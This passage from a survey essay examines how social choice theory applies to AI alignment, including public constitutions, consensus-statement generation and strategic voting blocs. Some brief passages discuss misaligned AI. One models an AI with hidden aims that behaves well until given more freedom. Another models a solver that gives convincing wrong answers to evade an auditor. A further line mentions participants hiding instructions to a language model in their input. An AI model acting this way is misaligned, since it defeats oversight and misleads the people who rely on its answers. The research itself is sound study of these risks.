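*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is not quite right, since the smaller group could block what the larger one wanted. But this protects only groups that Polis detects. A statement would still score above 0.92 if 5% of participants rejected it, all of them in the larger group, and everyone else agreed with it. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.66 if there are four.

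About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than bad. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
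| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |

Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equally helpful and harmless, but Anthropic's version won about 53% of the harmlessness comparisons, a gap that is just barely statistically significant. The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group's opinions, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. It was more forthcoming on matters of evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

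These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the public model obeyed its principles. Participants also voted on general statements without seeing how a model might apply them. This may partly explain the high agreement, since people who all want an "unbiased" chatbot may disagree about which answers are biased.

### Public input at OpenAI

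OpenAI has consulted the public on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed it in response to some of the disagreements. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor, participants came from 19 countries, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, puts agreement at 80% and mentions new guidelines on political content. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such consultations.

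OpenAI's process is a consultation rather than a vote. Staff review the disagreements and decide which ones justify a change. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a formula ranked the statements, although researchers moderated and edited them. OpenAI's staff can use participants' explanations and reject a popular but dangerous idea, but participants have no guarantee that a given level of support will change anything.

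### A slate that represents everyone

Polis can select only statements that somebody has submitted, and a wording that everyone could accept may not be among them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the options. The goal is a slate of $k$ statements that represents the opinions of $n$ people in proportion to how many hold each one.

The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, requires assigning $n$ people to $k$ statements so that each statement represents $n/k$ people, up to rounding, and no group of at least $n/k$ people has a good reason to object. A group has such a reason if all its members would give some other possible statement at least a certain rating, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people with similar enough views have a claim to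 be represented.

The procedure needs two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how a person would rate a statement. A generative query takes a set of people and a number $r$, and writes the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in the set is as high as possible. The procedure then repeats three steps until it has $k$ statements:

1. Ask for a statement that suits some $n/k$ of the remaining people as well as possible.
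2. Find the $n/k$ people who would rate it highest, and assign them to it.
3. Set these people aside.

To see why this works, suppose that 20 people had a good reason to object because they would all rate some other statement at 5 or more and the one they were assigned below 5. When the procedure assigned the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the generative query could have returned the statement they prefer. The statement it returned must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. Everyone assigned that statement, including that first person, rates it at 5 or more, which contradicts the assumption.

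Balance matters because a slate can mislead readers about how common an opinion is. In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine that nine people out of ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each view represents everyone's view but makes the group look evenly split.

The proof assumes perfect queries, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues show that no procedure can give the guarantee if the generative query reads too few people at a time. With 100 people and five statements, 16 is too few. Even if each query reads an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially. But these results depend on contrived opinions. If opinions vary in a limited number of ways, a random sample is enough, and its size does not depend on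 population size.

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about abortion and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the queries. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Three of the five resulting statements favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of hardship. The researchers then asked 100 other people to rate the statements and assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating.

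Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the texts and asked for five statements, the figure was 78. The largest group they found that would prefer a statement from the other slate had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. The procedure did better, but most of its success seems to come from the language model's ability to summarise opinions.

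Boehmer and colleagues extend the guarantee to imperfect queries and limit the slate's total word count. A tenth of the participants can then claim about ten words of a 100-word slate. If the query results contain errors, a group must be larger, or more dissatisfied, to be sure of representation. In four tests on drug reviews and a discussion about improving a city, their system did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. They also mention that the original procedure produced a slate on how far chatbots should be personalised.

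### One statement for the whole group

A slate can contain statements that contradict one another. This is useful for describing opinions or designing several models, but a shared rule must be consistent. If $k$ is 1, the procedure above searches for the statement that the least satisfied person would rate highest.

The Habermas machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, also seeks a single statement. A language model drafts several candidates from the group's written opinions. The system then uses Schulze's rule to combine rankings of these drafts. This rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares chains of majority victories. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it. Fish and colleagues report that participants preferred the results to statements by human mediators.

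Blair and Larson (October 2025) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that voting on drafts comes too late if the drafts already reflect the language model's biases. Their method uses fairness to guide the choice of each token. It prompts a language model with each person's opinion and assumes that the person likes a text more when the model assigns it a higher probability.

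They first describe a lottery over complete statements. Let $u_i(p)$ be person $i$'s expected utility from lottery $p$. The method chooses the lottery $p^*$ that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. This lottery is in the core, which means that no group can do better with its share of the probability. A group $S$ out of $n$ people would object to $p^*$ if there were another lottery $p'$ for which

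$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(p') \ge u_i(p^*) \quad \text{for everyone in } S$$

and the inequality were strict for at least one of them. But at the maximum of Nash welfare, the ratios $u_i(p')/u_i(p^*)$ add up to at most $n$ over the whole population. If $S$ objected, each of its members would have a ratio of at least $n/|S|$, and one would have more, so the members' ratios alone would add up to more than $n$.

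For the 100 annotators, the result depends on how much the 51 value the hedged answer. If they value it at 0.9, the lottery always picks it. If they value it at 0, the lottery picks the direct answer 51% of the time and the hedged one 49%.

However, the method cannot consider every possible text, since even two options per token give about $10^{15}$ texts of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson suggest choosing several tokens at a time, but the guarantee then covers only the texts that remain, which may not include the best ones.

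To write a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the text with the highest probability under the least satisfied person's model. They measure this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. The table gives the average perplexity for the least satisfied person on three issues from the Habermas machine's data.

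| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial texts at each step | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas machine, reproduced by prompting a small model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas machine | 15.69 |

The comparison favours the search methods because they minimise perplexity, the quantity being compared. The original Habermas machine also used a different language model, and text written by another model tends to have a higher perplexity regardless of its content. In a separate test, Blair and Larson found that this kind of score only weakly predicted people's ratings of statements about abortion. The results show that the search works, but not that people would prefer its statements to those of the Habermas machine, which people have judged directly.

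### What a bloc could gain

All these procedures rely on honest input, and none comes with a proof that honesty is the best strategy. They differ in how much damage a dishonest bloc could do.

In Collective Constitutional AI, blocking a principle is easier than adding one. A statement's score is the product of its support rates in each group, so a statement with 95% support in both groups scores 0.90. If a fifth of the smaller group, or about 7% of all participants, votes against it despite supporting it, the score drops to 0.71 and the statement misses the cut-off. A bloc that voted distinctively enough to form its own group could reject any statement, because zero support in one group makes the score zero. To add a principle, the bloc would need high support in every group.

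Proportional slates limit what a bloc can take from others. If 20 people with similar views report them honestly, the guarantee still applies to them, whatever the other 80 say. The procedure is weakest in the last round, when it has to please everyone who is left, because a person who claims to find every compromise worthless can pull the statement towards their own position. Fish and colleagues also warn that participants could hide instructions to the language model in their answers. They suggest a final vote in which the slate passes only if no participant's own statement reveals a violation, but 20 people could block a fair slate by pretending to be dissatisfied.

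The Habermas machine uses a voting rule to choose among several drafts, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some participants can gain by misreporting their rankings. Participants could also influence the revision by exaggerating their criticism.

Annotators can gain by exaggerating under both of Blair and Larson's methods. If the 51 annotators value the hedged answer at 0.9 but claim it is worth nothing, the lottery gives the direct answer a 51% chance instead of always selecting the hedged one. Each of them gains about 0.05, and each of the other 49 loses 0.51.

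Like other rules that protect the worst-off person, the search for a single statement can give people more influence if they exaggerate their opinions. Suppose a compromise has a perplexity of 3 for one person and 4 for another, while the first person's favourite text has 2 and 6. The search picks the compromise because its highest perplexity is lower. If the first person writes a more extreme opinion, and their model's perplexity rises to 9 for the compromise and 5 for the favourite, the search picks the favourite. Someone with an unusual writing style might gain extra influence in the same way without meaning to.

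Reward ensembles seem safer. A bloc with 10% of the annotators can claim about 10% of the weight, and drawing a reward model at random resembles random dictatorship, under which nobody gains by lying. But many sets of reward models can fit the same labels, so a bloc might still use false labels to steer training toward a set it prefers.

OpenAI's consultation has no fixed formula that participants could exploit, and staff may notice a coordinated campaign. But without a fixed formula, participants can't check whether the company gave their answers proper weight.

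### Treating the whole system as a voting rule

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose extending collective control well beyond fine-tuning. They identify decisions throughout development that the public may have preferences about, and match these decisions to known problems in social choice. People could vote on whether to build a system for a given purpose, which kinds of data to train it on, and how much energy it may use. For numerical decisions, such as the highest acceptable error rate, they suggest rules based on the median.

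They treat the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election in which the candidates are values. This would allow formal guarantees, which they say Collective Constitutional AI lacks. Under a proportional rule, a tenth of the voters could choose about nine of 95 principles. But the resulting constitution might include one principle requiring a model to speak frankly about religion and another forbidding it to criticise religion, and the model would have to resolve the conflict. Group-aware consensus mostly avoids such conflicts by leaving out whatever divides the groups, but those may be the issues on which people most need a rule.

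Bachmann and colleagues also propose a way to test finished systems from the outside. They describe an AI system as a function $f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n)$ that takes a user's input $X$ and the stated preferences $P_i$ of everyone with a stake in the result. An evaluator can then measure how often the system violates axioms from voting theory. To test participation, for example, the evaluator removes a person's preferences and counts how often the output gets better for that person. To test unanimity, the evaluator compares the output with what the system produces when it ignores everyone's preferences, and counts how often everyone prefers the second output.

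The anonymity axiom requires a system to treat everyone equally, but a system that ignores everybody also satisfies it. The participation axiom guarantees that people don't lose by stating their preferences, but not that they do best by stating them honestly. No single response can satisfy everyone, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking whether the same people keep losing over many responses. In their example, a chatbot that advises school leavers is unfair to a university with relevant courses if it repeatedly leaves that university out. They call for benchmarks to measure such failures but have not yet run any tests.

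## Which alignment problems does preference aggregation leave unsolved?

A voting rule can help align a model only if we have preferences to combine, have decided whose preferences count, and can get the model to act on the result. Social choice theory takes all three conditions for granted.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment research relies too heavily on preferences. They criticise four common assumptions: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

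One objection to preference aggregation is that "preference" can mean several things. In one example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The same users might say no if the developer asked whether the model should do this. A voting rule works equally well on either set of answers, so the developer can't use it to decide which question to ask.

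RLHF annotators often judge how well a response meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than report their own preferences. If most of them don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will label it harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could recruit annotators from the groups most affected by a harm, who also tend to know more about it, or even base the label on the strongest objection instead of the majority vote.

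They also doubt that one score can represent values that people find hard to compare. Suppose someone can't say whether a frank or a gentle reply to a grieving friend is better. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a typo in the frank reply would make it the better one. But the person may still be unable to choose after the correction. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, and gives the two replies nearly equal scores. If a language model is then trained on those scores with little penalty for drifting from its original behavior, the typo could determine which reply it writes.

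The best reply in defense of preference aggregation is that a voting rule can combine rankings made on any basis. People can rank responses by what the model ought to say as easily as by what they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They want to keep preferences as evidence about people's values, and they describe training for helpfulness and harmlessness as, in effect, alignment with norms. But they reject making the satisfaction of combined preferences the goal.

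*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then revenue for the market. Each system may do what its operator wants while the user ends up scrolling compulsively. An earlier working document by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force more bluntly calls the combined toolkit of microeconomics, game theory, mechanism design, welfare economics and social choice theory inadequate for redesigning institutions, because its models treat compulsive scrolling as people getting what they want.

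Economists can exclude choices made under addiction or other distorting conditions. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone first has to decide which conditions distort a choice, and that this judgment must come from outside the theory of preferences.

### What to combine instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. A good assistant, for instance, tells its user when it is unsure what they want, leaves hard choices to them and refuses to harm others. A self-driving car needs different norms. This approach is broadly contractualist, meaning that rules get their force from fair agreement. People can agree on a rule without a common scale for measuring everyone's utility.

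Edelman and colleagues add that plain written principles leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. They propose "thick models of value", which also record why a value matters and how it relates to other values.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about cases such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If surveyed about their preferences, people would disagree over what to recommend, and if asked for principles, they might give slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". The model instead asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, and they may mention kindness or support.

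People on both sides can agree on kindness, but only if the method sets some answers aside. Edelman and colleagues list "Follow Biblical teachings" among the ideological statements that a good method should filter out. It may be some participants' most basic value. Edelman and colleagues say they restrict the form of values and leave the content open, but restricting form can evidently exclude content too. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

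### Do norms escape the impossibility theorems?

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of anything, including values. Three people's rankings of honesty, kindness and loyalty can produce a Condorcet cycle just as their rankings of responses can.

*The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) models community standards in law, where people judge which behaviour is acceptable and the group's standard is an interval. It suggests that such judgments are a reasonable starting point for AI alignment too, and notes that preferences are known to be difficult to aggregate. Suppose five people rate how crude a chatbot's jokes may be, and set the limit at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The group can adopt the median, 5, and no cycle arises, because crudeness lies on a line. Single-peaked preferences avoid Arrow's theorem for the same reason, so aggregation is easier here because of the structure of the question, whether people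 report judgments or preferences.

The difficulty returns when yes-or-no norms are logically connected. In the earlier example, two thirds of the public let a chatbot discuss politics and two thirds let it state opinions, but only a third wanted it to state political opinions. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that when questions are logically connected, no rule that treats all people alike and all propositions alike can always turn consistent individual judgments into complete and consistent collective ones.

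Arrow's theorem applies only to procedures that produce a full ranking of the options, so it doesn't cover negotiation in which people may fail to agree. The result then depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators prefer a direct answer to a hedged one and a hedged one to a refusal, while the other 49 prefer the hedged answer to the refusal and the refusal to the direct answer. If any change needs everyone's consent and the default is a refusal, all 100 would accept the hedged answer instead, but if the default is the direct answer, the 51 would block any change.

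| If nobody agrees, the model gives | Change that everyone accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The direct answer | None | Direct answer |
| The hedged answer | None | Hedged answer |
| A refusal | To the hedged answer | Hedged answer |

When people can veto changes, whoever sets the starting point largely determines the outcome. Vetoes also reward people who pretend they can't accept a compromise. Gibbard's theorem about strategic messages applies to negotiations as well as ballots.

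Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the danger of deadlock is smaller than it looks. When a system hardly affects anyone but its users, people who disagree can each use a different one. In other cases, developers could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. This takes less time than actual negotiation, but somebody has to predict the agreement, and the people affected may reject the prediction.

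### Answers that change from one week to the next

All these methods rely on people giving roughly the same answer when asked the same question twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, with 30 people in one study and 82 in another. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated some pairs but changed the order in which the patients and their features appeared.

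People were least consistent on controversial pairs, where the choice of voting rule matters most. Across the two studies, they departed from their usual answer on these pairs about 10–18% of the time. Someone who does so 14% of the time, if asked the same question twice, will give different answers about 24% of the time, assuming each answer is independent. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals were also consistent, giving their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the second study.

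Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The error rate of models fitted to individuals was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

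Some participants came to rely more on the one feature they cared about most, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought. A developer should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from clearer thinking, but the choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

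A large group can absorb some of this noise. If 60% prefer the first patient and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time, the first patient still gets 57% of the votes. But noise can reverse the result when one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 55% prefer the first patient but choose the other 20% of the time, while the remaining 45% choose against their preference only 2% of the time. The first patient then gets only 45% of the votes and loses. Neither study shows how often noise changes group decisions in this way, and both asked laypeople about hypothetical cases.

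*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems, so a system can gain approval by changing what its users want. Suppose a chatbot persuades 20 of the 49 annotators to rank the direct answer first, the hedged one second and the refusal last. The Borda winner changes from the hedged answer to the direct one, which wins by 142 points to 129. The voting rule would give the same result if those 20 people had changed their minds after careful thought.

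### Who votes, and with what weight?

Even if we settle what people should report, somebody has to choose which people to include, how to weight them and which voting rule to use. Could the group vote on the rule?

Suppose the 100 annotators vote on which of three rules to use. Copeland's rule would elect the direct answer, the Borda count would elect the hedged one, and the third would always elect the refusal. If the annotators care only about the result, they rank the rules as they rank the responses. Copeland's rule then wins if the vote is counted by Copeland's rule, and the Borda count wins if it is counted by the Borda count, so the outcome depends on a rule chosen before the vote. Similarly, a vote on who may vote needs an electorate before it can start.

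*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) accepts Baum's argument that social choice can't settle such questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues' formula for social welfare also leaves them open, because it gives each person a weight that the designer has to supply.

In practice, recruitment determines whose preferences count and how much. An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who labels 100, and anyone the developer doesn't recruit has none. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six families of language models from five companies. The documents rarely explained how to rank conflicting goals, often left unclear who had chosen the goals, and gave few details about how the companies selected annotators. The paper reports that Anthropic's early annotators were based in the United States and that 68% were White.

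Screening annotators changes the weights further. OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Suppose applicants split evenly on a contested question, and a screening test admits 90% of those who share the designers' view and 30% of the others. People who share the designers' view then make up 75% of the pool before any comparisons are collected.

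Whether this is a fault depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, one of which can involve two kinds of evidence.

| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | As error |
| Giving evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As error, which a majority vote can reduce |
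| Giving evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | As part of the finding, so keep the shares |
| Exercising authority on the public's behalf | A random or representative sample | As a conflict that needs a fair rule |

OpenAI's screening makes sense in the first role but would be indefensible in the last. Discarding annotators who disagree with the rest has the same drawback. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they represent the public as a group, and probably only if the company has agreed to give it to them. By this test, OpenAI's later survey about its Model Spec mainly gathered evidence, since staff decided which disagreements justified a change.

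Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. Experts could check medical facts while a representative panel decides how much swearing is acceptable. This is the most practical answer to the problem, but the company still decides which questions go to the panel and which public the panel represents. Even in Collective Constitutional AI, which used an explicit formula to count votes, the researchers first chose to recruit only American adults.

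*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* adds that voting and public discussion can make principles legitimate, because people have then actively endorsed them. Countries also have to decide who may vote on who may vote. They usually start with the electorate they inherited and change it over time, but a company whose users live all over the world has no inherited electorate.

### Delegating to an AI whose aims are unknown

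Even if preference aggregation yields the right goal, training may produce a model that pursues a different one. Economists have begun to study this problem with delegation theory, which concerns how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than you do and may want something different.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who can let an AI decide whom to treat. In their main example, applied to 900 patients, a treatment would help 400 and harm 500. Each patient helped counts as 1, each patient harmed as −1, and each patient left untreated as 0. The hospital knows these totals but can't tell which patients would benefit. An AI with enough information can tell, but it may want to help patients or to harm them.

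As safeguards, the hospital can fix the number of patients the AI treats, which is easy to check afterwards, and limit how much the AI's information reveals about who will benefit. Suppose the hospital weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8.

| Arrangement | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited information, 400 treated | 400 | −400 | −100 |
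| Limited information, 150 treated | 150 | −50 | 25 |

In the last row, the AI may learn that a patient is certain to benefit, but never that a patient's chance is below one third. An aligned AI can find 150 patients who will all benefit. At worst, a misaligned one picks 150 patients who each have a one-third chance of benefiting, which helps 50 and harms 100.

With unlimited information, each unit of possible gain comes with a unit of possible loss, however many patients the hospital lets the AI treat. In this example, limiting the information raises the possible gain to three units for each unit of possible loss. If a treatment usually fails, the best limits let the AI identify sure successes but not sure failures. If it usually works, they let the AI identify sure failures but not sure successes.

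Fudenberg and Liang also show where to use the AI first. In their example, the treatment helps 44% of younger adults, 70% of the middle-aged and 10% of the oldest patients. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and for the youngest last. The closer the treatment's success rate in a group is to 50%, the more the hospital stands to gain from delegation relative to the risk.

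The hospital has to know how much its data could reveal, which is hard because a capable AI might infer something from a doctor's notes that no human reader would notice. In the model, the AI either fully shares the hospital's goal or fully opposes it, and it acts only once. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to later work. Repetition would let the hospital learn from results, but a misaligned AI could behave well until it had more freedom.

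Other economists have studied related safeguards. Fudenberg and Liang cite work on screening AI systems through controlled tests, and a result that competition among differently misaligned AIs can serve people about as well as one aligned AI. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), Bergemann, Koh and Morris analyse more generally how to design rules for AI systems whose capabilities and aims are both unknown.

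### Alignment as equilibrium design

Another proposal draws on the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the likelihood and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this idea to a "solver" model that answers questions and an "auditor" model that decides whether to check the answers. They use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, and they don't assume that the models consciously weigh rewards.

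Let $g$ be the solver's gain from a convincing wrong answer, and $d$ the difference between its reward for an answer that passes and its reward when the auditor catches it. The auditor earns $c$ for catching a bad answer, loses $f$ for challenging a good one and pays $a$ for every audit. In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If $g$ is smaller than $d$ and audits are costly but worth making when answers are bad, the only equilibrium has these probabilities:

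$$P(\text{audit}) = \frac{g}{d}, \qquad P(\text{good answer}) = \frac{c-a}{c+f}$$

Suppose $g$ is 1, $d$ is 4, $c$ is 3, and $a$ and $f$ are 1. The auditor checks 25% of answers, and half the answers are good. Doubling $d$ by punishing the solver more heavily makes audits less necessary, so the auditor checks only 12.5% of answers, but still only half are good. Raising the auditor's reward $c$ to 9 increases the share of good answers to 80%. The share can't reach 100% while audits cost anything, because an auditor who never finds a bad answer has no reason to look for one.

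Training doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as it proceeds. They tested this on programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to expose a mistake. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced the best results.

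Wrong code fell from 62% of all responses to 29%, but stayed at about 60% under the main alternatives. On a separate set of 400 problems, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with fixed rewards. But the solver improved partly by declining more often. It solved fewer of the 400 problems than the fixed-reward model, and scored lower than the original model on the researchers' own measure of value. The researchers ran each method only once. Programming also has tests that show whether an answer is right, and no such test exists when annotators disagree about what makes a good answer.

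These models connect economics to alignment without using voting theory, because the AI is now the party with hidden aims and the designer's goal is given. A developer would need such safeguards even if all annotators agreed. But someone still has to set the designer's goal. Agarwal and colleagues gave correct code a value of 1, an undetected mistake −1 and a refusal 0.1. For a chatbot that answers questions about religion or abortion, people would disagree about those numbers, and the developer would again have to decide whose numbers to use.
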